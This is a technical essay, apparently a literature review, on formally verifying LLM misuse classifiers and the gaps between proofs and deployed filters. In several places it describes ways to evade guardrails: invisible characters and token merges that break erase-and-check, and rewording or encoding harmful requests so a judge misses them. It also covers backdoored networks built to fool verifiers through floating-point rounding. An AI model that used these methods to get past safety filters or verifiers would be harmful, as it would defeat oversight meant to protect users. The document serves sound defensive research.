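The coverage figures seem more informative than a long list of SAT results, but they don't rank the classifiers in the same order as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). GPT-2 has the lowest AUC of the three, 0.82, but the highest coverage at the optimal threshold. Llama has the highest AUC, 0.99, and the second-highest coverage.

Coverage counts only harmful vectors, so lowering the threshold always raises it. GPT-2 flags a quarter of harmless texts at its optimal threshold of 0.37, while Llama flags 3% at its optimal threshold of 0.80. BERT reaches 100% coverage at its pessimistic threshold but also flags 59 of 100 harmless texts. Coverage is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

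BERT's mixture has only one component, with a full covariance matrix. When such a Gaussian is fitted in the standard way, $m$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of $z$ over the 10,000 texts, and the structure in the other dimensions doesn't affect the result. The certificate therefore amounts to fitting a bell curve to the 10,000 values of $z$ and calculating the share of the curve above the threshold.

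The two coverage figures imply that BERT's average harmful text scored about 0.5, barely above the threshold of 0.48. The abstract attributes BERT's fall in coverage from 100% to 55% to a "sparsely populated safety margin". Put more simply, about 45% of the fitted distribution scores between 0.13 and 0.48, so raising the threshold from 0.13 to 0.48 excludes that 45%.

The Gaussian estimates are also lower than the test results. BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful texts used to choose its threshold, but the Gaussian gives 55%. Llama caught all 100, but the Gaussian gives 80%. Either those 100 texts were easier than the other 10,000 or the Gaussians fit the scores badly, for instance because the scores have a long tail on the low side. Llama also had too few texts to fit a full covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, so its mixture ignores correlations between coordinates, which Kezins and colleagues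 acknowledge may understate the true spread.

Counting how many of the 10,000 texts are above the threshold would be enough, and it requires no assumption about their distribution. As an estimate for further texts from the same source, the resulting share has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The Gaussian adds only a guess about the shape of the tail, and an attacker's requests are not random samples from a Gaussian.

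### What verifying the head leaves out

Kezins and colleagues state most of the method's limits. The regions cover only the kinds of harm in the texts that define them, so the certificates don't cover misuse involving weapons, breaches of privacy or encouragement of self-harm. Boxes fit worse as the vectors gain dimensions. Counterexamples cannot be turned back into prompts, and the method gives no guarantee about the Transformer that produces the vectors.

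The last of these matters most, because a linear head has almost no behaviour to verify. It flags exactly the vectors for which

$$w \cdot x + b > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

This single inequality determines how the head classifies every possible vector, and the boundary between the two classes is flat. The head therefore can't have an unexpected pocket of vectors classified differently from those around them, as a network with hidden layers can. But an operator doesn't know which texts the Transformer maps to each side of the boundary. When someone rewords a harmful request, the Transformer determines where the new vector lands, and a proof about the head holds whether that vector is inside the region or far from it.

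The convex hull of a set of points is tighter than any box around them, and checking it requires only the scores of those points. This is a counterexample to the suggestion by Kezins and colleagues that tighter regions would have to be non-convex and would lose the closed formula.

Their broader conclusion, that current defences lack deterministic guarantees, is probably true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The three classifiers were research models, and training and verifying all of them took about four GPU hours. Nobody has applied the method to a deployed filter such as Anthropic's. The missing counts would be easy to supply, since the code is public and the experiment needs so little computing time. There appears to be no published reply or replication. The Hugging Face page for the paper by Kezins and colleagues, dated 11 May 2026, has no comments and lists one dataset that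 cites the paper.

### Was it the first?

The paper claims to present the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers and says that no earlier work had verified whether such a classifier enforces its constitution. Several earlier papers had proved properties of classifiers of the same kind, but the paper cites none of those discussed here.

Erase-and-check is the closest method in purpose. Kumar and colleagues presented it in 2023 as the first defence against adversarial prompts with certifiable guarantees. Its guarantees cover the whole filter, including the Transformer.

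In an earlier paper, *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested whether certified protection against word substitutions would also make toxicity classifiers treat comments about different groups more equally. They trained the classifiers on Jigsaw, a collection of about 1.8 million online comments labelled for toxicity. Training a convolutional network against interval bounds, using Jia and colleagues' method, raised its certified accuracy from 27.0% to 93.4%, while its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.957 to 0.913. For BERT they used SAFER, which takes a vote over random synonym substitutions, and certified accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.7%.

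Those figures are less impressive than they look, because only about 8% of the comments in the public Jigsaw data are toxic. A classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would have a certified accuracy of about 92% on a test set with the same proportion of toxic comments. Still, researchers were certifying toxicity classifiers, one of them based on BERT, five years before *Beyond Red-Teaming*. The toxic-comment detector that Du and colleagues certified also dates from 2021.

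*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) came out in the same month as the paper by Kezins and colleagues. It describes certificates that cover simultaneous changes to the text and image inputs of LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that judges both together. The certified radius for text was small, which the paper attributes to the unsafe prompts, where changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the verdict between safe and unsafe.

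*Beyond Red-Teaming* is still new in the kind of property it verifies. Earlier certificates protect the verdict on a given text from edits to that text. Kezins and colleagues instead wrote a specification of harmful content itself and checked a classifier built on an eight-billion-parameter model against it. Casadio and colleagues had already used this form of specification for medical questions and questions about robots, so the new step was to apply it to toxicity and to the classifier's own final layer. The specification contains only examples of toxic text and no rules, so checking a classifier against it does not show that the classifier enforces a constitution.

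### Heads with hidden layers

The equivalence between testing the points and proving the hull depends on the head being linear. Take a head with two ReLUs that reads a single number $x$:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5$$

Two texts at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ both give $s = 0.5$, so a threshold of 0.5 on $\sigma(s)$ flags them. Halfway between them, at $x = 0$, $s$ is $-0.5$ and the classifier does not flag the point. A solver would find this gap, but testing only the two texts would miss it. A non-linear head is therefore harder to verify, and a proof about it is more useful.

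The worst-corner formula fails for the same reason, since the lowest score may lie in the interior of the box. A verifier must go back to computing bounds and splitting on individual ReLUs. The safeNLP results show that this is feasible for a small head, though thousands of inputs would make it slower. The Gaussian formula also fails, because a ReLU sets negative values to zero and its output is no longer Gaussian. One could instead draw random vectors from the fitted mixture and count how many the head flags, which gives an estimate with a margin of error.

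Google DeepMind has tried many heads of this kind. Kramár and colleagues tested probes that pass each token's vector through a small ReLU network before combining the results. In their MultiMax design, each of several heads $h$ then takes the highest value over all the tokens, and the score is the total:

$$f = \sum_{h} \max_{j}\ v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of the small network for token $j$, and $v_h$ is a list of learned weights. Without the small network, a verifier could find the lowest score over a box exactly by linear programming, because each maximum is the smallest number that is at least as large as every $v_h \cdot y_j$. With the small network's ReLUs, the verifier again has to split the problem into cases.

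### Probes on several layers

Anthropic's probe, described by Cunningham and colleagues, is closer to what Kezins and colleagues verified. It joins the activations from several layers of the guarded model into one long vector, then applies a linear function and a sigmoid, so the worst-corner formula applies unchanged. In their tests, the probe worked best when it used every layer, letting through about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks, and performed worse as they used fewer layers.

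The hard part would be defining the region of activations to verify. Cunningham and colleagues describe an all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, which makes a vector of 188,416 numbers. Given the smallest box in that space that contains 10,000 harmful texts, a new harmful text would fall outside it in about 38 dimensions on average. Most points in the box would also be impossible for any text to produce, because each layer's activations are computed from those of the layer before. A corner of the box might combine layer 10's activations from one text with layer 11's from another. Ruling out such combinations would mean verifying the Transformer layers in between, which the method was meant to avoid.

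The probe also gives a score after every token, and in deployment it smooths the scores with a moving average. Smoothing is linear, so the formula can easily include it. The specification has to change, though, because a harmful exchange usually begins with harmless words, and Cunningham and colleagues designed the training not to penalize the probe for scoring such an opening as harmless. The new specification has to require that the smoothed score pass the threshold before the harmful material has been output. This requirement applies to a whole sequence of vectors, so a box around one vector per text cannot express it. Even a proof that the probe meets it would show only that the exchange goes on to the second classifier.

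## From a proved model to a deployed filter

A proof about a misuse classifier concerns a mathematical function, but users send messages to a running system. Ordinary software cleans each message and splits it into tokens, hardware computes an approximate score, and the operator compares that score with a threshold. The deployed filter flags a message $s$ when

$$\hat f\big(t(n(s))\big) > \tau$$

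where $n$ normalises the text, $t$ is the tokenizer, and $\hat f$ is the classifier as the hardware computes it. Most proofs concern $f$, the same classifier in exact arithmetic, over a set of token sequences or vectors. Each difference between the two can invalidate the proof for the deployed filter.

### Text before the model

Normalisation can extend a proof to more inputs. If the normaliser $n$ deletes invisible characters, versions of a request that differ only in those characters produce the same tokens, so a proof for one version covers the rest. Without this deletion, an attacker who inserts an invisible character may produce a token sequence outside the proved set.

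The guarded model also has to read the normalised text. If normalisation removes a passage in an unusual alphabet from the filter's copy but the guarded model still receives it, the proof covers a different message from the one the model answers. The same happens if the filter reads only the first few thousand tokens of a longer message.

Tokenisation can break the guarantee of erase-and-check, which seems to need no knowledge of the model. The method relies on recovering the original request by erasing the tokens the attacker added. Suppose a request ends in "lab" and the attacker adds "el" directly after it. A tokeniser may read "label" as one token, and erasing that token also removes the end of the request. None of the shortened versions is then the original, so the guarantee does not apply. Erasing characters instead of tokens would fix this, but the filter would have to check more versions.

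### Rounding

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer, 1, as does using double precision, which has 64 bits per number.

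Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that refute a completed robustness proof. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and two small image classifiers. For each of 64 images, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could barely prove robustness, found the allowed change that came closest to changing the classification, and added tiny random changes to it. They tested each image against five standard ways of computing the same network and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 with the fastest but least accurate method.

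These failures occurred where the proved margin was almost zero. Requiring a larger margin is guaranteed to prevent them only if that margin exceeds a proved limit on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify its rounding errors.

For a linear head such as those that Kezins and colleagues verified, that limit is easy to derive. With $d$ inputs, each term of $w \cdot x + b$ goes through at most about $d$ roundings, and in single precision each rounding changes a value by at most one part in $2^{24}$. Whatever the order of addition, the total error is therefore at most about

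$$d \cdot 2^{-24} \Big(|b| + \sum_i |w_i x_i|\Big)$$

For 4,096 inputs, the first factor is about 0.00024. If the bracket is at most 50, the error is at most about 0.0122, so a proof with a margin of 0.013 before the sigmoid still holds after rounding in the head. No comparably simple calculation gives a useful limit for a deep Transformer, where errors pass through many layers.

### Networks built to deceive a verifier

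Rounding becomes more dangerous when someone designs a network to exploit it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output that the deployed network can produce. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier a backdoor that changes its answers, and a unit that switches the backdoor on depending on the result of a sum like the one above. One version had 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

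Other versions detected the order of addition. On one graphics processor, a network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. A service that batches users' requests could likewise compute different scores for the same text as traffic changes, although the differences would be tiny in an ordinary network.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on four kinds of backdoor. All ten configurations caught the easiest of the three order backdoors but missed the hardest, as well as the precision backdoor. The hardest order backdoor never activated in the eight environments they tried, but a practically sound verifier would still have to allow for it. Two of the methods, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, are components of α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list among the 2026 competitors.

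A company that verifies its own classifier has little reason to plant such a backdoor, so the result matters more to an auditor who receives a model from someone else. Szász and colleagues expect that a verifier will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software to be sound in practice. If the order of operations, precision and rounding rules are all fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows them exactly is sound for the deployed network.

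### Quantisation

Operators often quantise a model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. This changes the function the model computes, so a property proved for the original may not hold for the quantised version. Suppose a head computes $0.6x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 1.15$, and the property is that the result is positive whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 2. The lowest value is 0.05, so the property holds. Rounding each coefficient and the constant to the nearest quarter gives $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1.25$, whose lowest value is $-0.25$, so the property fails.

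The safe course is to verify the quantised version. Song and colleagues' tool, QNNVerifier, does this by analysing the code that runs the network, including its fixed-point or floating-point operations. On small networks, Song and colleagues found no relevant difference in safety between number formats. But verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that tools that check program code do not scale well to large networks.

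Quantisation can also remove the rounding problem. Jia and Rinard suggest making every activation a multiple of one step size and every weight a multiple of another. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible numerical error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of that product recovers the exact answer, so the verifier and the deployed network agree.

### Proofs that an independent program can check

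Verifiers are complicated programs that use floating point, so an UNSAT answer may be wrong even for the exact network. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) modified Marabou to output a proof with each UNSAT answer. The proof is a tree of the solver's case splits, and each leaf lists multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

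The small network from the section on solvers needs only one leaf. The solver looked for inputs with $s \le 0$, where $s = h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so $h_1 \ge x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 \ge x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Adding these with multipliers of 1 gives

$$s \ \ge\ (x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 0.5 \ =\ 2x_1 - 1.5 \ \ge\ 0.1$$

which contradicts $s \le 0$. A checker only has to multiply and add, whereas the solver had to find the multipliers.

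Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 UNSAT answers about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The checker accepted every leaf in 97 of the proofs. Across all the proofs, 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves failed, and an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each one in under 20 seconds. All the UNSAT answers were therefore right, though some of the proofs were flawed. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs did not cover Marabou's preprocessing step. The method also handles only piecewise-linear functions, which excludes the softmax in a Transformer's attention layers.

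Later work has focused on proof size and the reliability of the checker. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed intermediate results that the final contradiction did not need. Across their benchmarks, this cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

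*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a checker that uses exact arithmetic and was about 150 times slower than the original. Its successor, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024), adds a machine-checked proof that the checker's core is sound.

A checked proof protects against errors in the verifier, but it is still about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that verifying in exact arithmetic does not help unless the deployed network also uses it. *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for describing neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, keeps exact, interval and finite-precision versions of a network's arithmetic separate so that a user can see which one a theorem covers.

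### Thresholds, retraining and other filters

A certificate is more useful if it records the lowest score in the region rather than just a yes or no. If that score is 0.82, the property holds for every threshold below 0.82, and the operator can change the threshold within that range without a new proof. A requirement to pass harmless texts holds only if the threshold is at least the highest score in the harmless region.

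Retraining changes a classifier's weights, so the classifier needs a new proof. The checker by Isac and colleagues first confirms that a proof matches its query, so it would reject an old proof if the user supplied the new weights. A probe can lose its guarantee even if its own weights stay the same, because updating the guarded model changes the internal vectors that the same text produces. A harmful request that used to fall inside the proved region may then fall outside it.

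Whether a proof about one filter holds for the whole system depends on how the operator combines the filters. If the system blocks a text whenever any filter flags it, a proof that one filter flags every text in a set is enough. In a cascade, where a second classifier examines only what the first one flags, a text gets through if either classifier passes it, so a proof about the second classifier protects only texts that reach it. For harmless texts, a proof that one classifier passes every text in a set is enough in the cascade, but the any-filter system needs that proof for every filter.

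### Meeting a specification and being right about the world

An operator could close all of these gaps and still have the wrong specification. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes two meanings of "formal verification". Computational verification proves that an output meets a stated specification, given the inputs. Semantic verification would prove a claim about the world, such as "this diagnosis is correct", which would require a formal description of the world. For a misuse classifier, "every vector in this box scores above 0.7" is a computational claim, and "the filter flags every request for help with a biological weapon" is a semantic one.

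Koomullil attempts only the computational kind. The framework leaves the language model unverified and uses Lean to check the structured steps around it. When a step depends on a human's or a model's judgement, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, the certificate lists that judgement as a named assumption.

One certificate concerns how far rewording a text moves its embedding. It is useful only if edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve the meaning. In the experiments, this held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short adversarial queries, which more closely resemble typical misuse requests.

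In another experiment, Koomullil used Lean to check an AI agent's proposed actions against written conditions before the actions ran. The system blocked 67% of the injected unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The remaining third got through because the written conditions did not cover them. These are one company author's tests in a controlled setting, but they illustrate how checks can be formally correct and still allow unsafe actions.

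### A classifier as judge

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability $p$ that a language model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. It leaves the definition of harm to a judge $H$, which labels any text 0 or 1 and can be a trained classifier, a person or a list of words. The method assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful however it continues. A word list always satisfies this assumption, but a trained classifier may not unless the system stops at the first flag, because later text can lower the classifier's score.

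The simpler of the two bounds comes from sampling. The researchers generate $n$ answers, count those that the judge flags, and compute a 95% confidence interval by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. If the judge flags none, the upper limit is

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

or about 26% for 12 answers. Bringing it down to 0.05% takes about 7,400 answers without a single flag. The lower limit stays at zero until the judge flags something, so sampling says little about rare failures.

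The new method gives a lower bound on $p$ that needs no confidence level. All possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A search program explores part of the tree, guided by a direction in the model's internal vectors that is associated with harmful answers. Whenever the judge flags a partial answer, the program adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. A search that misses harmful branches gives a weaker bound, but the total never exceeds $p$.

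The table gives results at one sampling setting, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each method.

| Model and request | Share flagged in the sample | 95% interval from sampling | Exact lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for a stated peaceful use | 0% | 0 to 26.4% | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 0% | 0 to 5.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
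| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to rob a bank | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | $5.2 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The exact bound proves that a flagged answer is possible even when sampling finds none, but it is far too low when flagged answers are common. For the bank request, it was almost six million times smaller than the lower limit from sampling. It also gives no upper limit, which an operator would need in order to show that a model is safe.

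Six of the seven experiments used word lists as judges, and the description of the seventh does not specify a judge. The list for the bank request included "gun" and "tunnel", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would count as harmful. The bounds are therefore valid statements about whether certain words appear. Nazeri and colleagues have not yet reported how the method performs with a misuse classifier as judge.

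### How the judge's errors pass through

Let $h$ be the true probability of a harmful answer and $m$ the share of harmful answers that the judge misses. If the judge never flags a harmless answer, it flags only the harmful ones that it catches, so

$$p = (1 - m)\,h, \qquad h = \frac{p}{1 - m}$$

When the judge flags 0.1% of answers, the true rate of harmful answers is 0.125% if it misses 20% of them, 1% if it misses 90%, and 10% if it misses 99%.

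Now suppose the judge also flags a share $a$ of harmless answers. Then

$$p = (1 - m)\,h + a\,(1 - h)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $h$ is at most $p/(1-m)$. If $m$ is known, an upper limit on the flagged rate $p$ therefore still gives an upper limit on the true rate $h$. A lower limit on $p$ is a less reliable guide to the true rate, because all the flagged answers might be false alarms.

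A developer can estimate $m$ on a labelled test set, but the estimate holds only for answers like those in the set. An attacker can ask for the answer in code, in another language or in harmless-sounding pieces, and will keep the prompts whose answers the judge misses. For those prompts, $m$ may be close to 1. If $m = 1$, every flag is a false alarm and the formula gives no limit on the true rate.

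The problem is worse if the operator uses the same classifier as both judge and filter. The harmful answers that reach users are then exactly the ones that the judge misses. If it never flags a harmless answer, the probability of such a miss is

$$m\,h = \frac{m}{1 - m}\,p$$

With a flagged rate of 0.1%, this is 0.025% for $m = 20\%$ and 0.9% for $m = 90\%$. More sampling improves the estimate of $p$ but not of $m$. Estimating $m$ requires someone to independently label a sample of unflagged answers.

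### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose a company gives an auditor a certificate that a classification head flags every vector in a list of boxes. The auditor can run an independent checker on the certificate, or recompute the worst corner of each box if the head is linear. Cryptographic fingerprints of the deployed weights, tokenizer and normalisation code would show whether they match the certified versions. The auditor can also send test messages to the live service and compare its scores with those from a local copy.

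If everything matches and the proved margin exceeds the rounding error, the auditor can conclude that the head flags every text whose computed vector falls inside a box. The auditor would also have to check what happens after a flag to conclude that the service blocks those texts. In the early Anthropic prototype, a deployment error let more text through even though the classifier had worked.

The auditor could not conclude that a newly worded harmful request will fall inside a box, or that the filter passes harmless traffic. Checking these claims requires fresh harmful requests and a sample of real queries.

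A positive lower bound certified by the method of Nazeri and colleagues would be enough to reject a claim that the model never produces an answer that the judge flags. An upper limit from sampling applies, at its stated confidence, only to one prompt, one judge and one set of sampling settings, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes even one word of the prompt.
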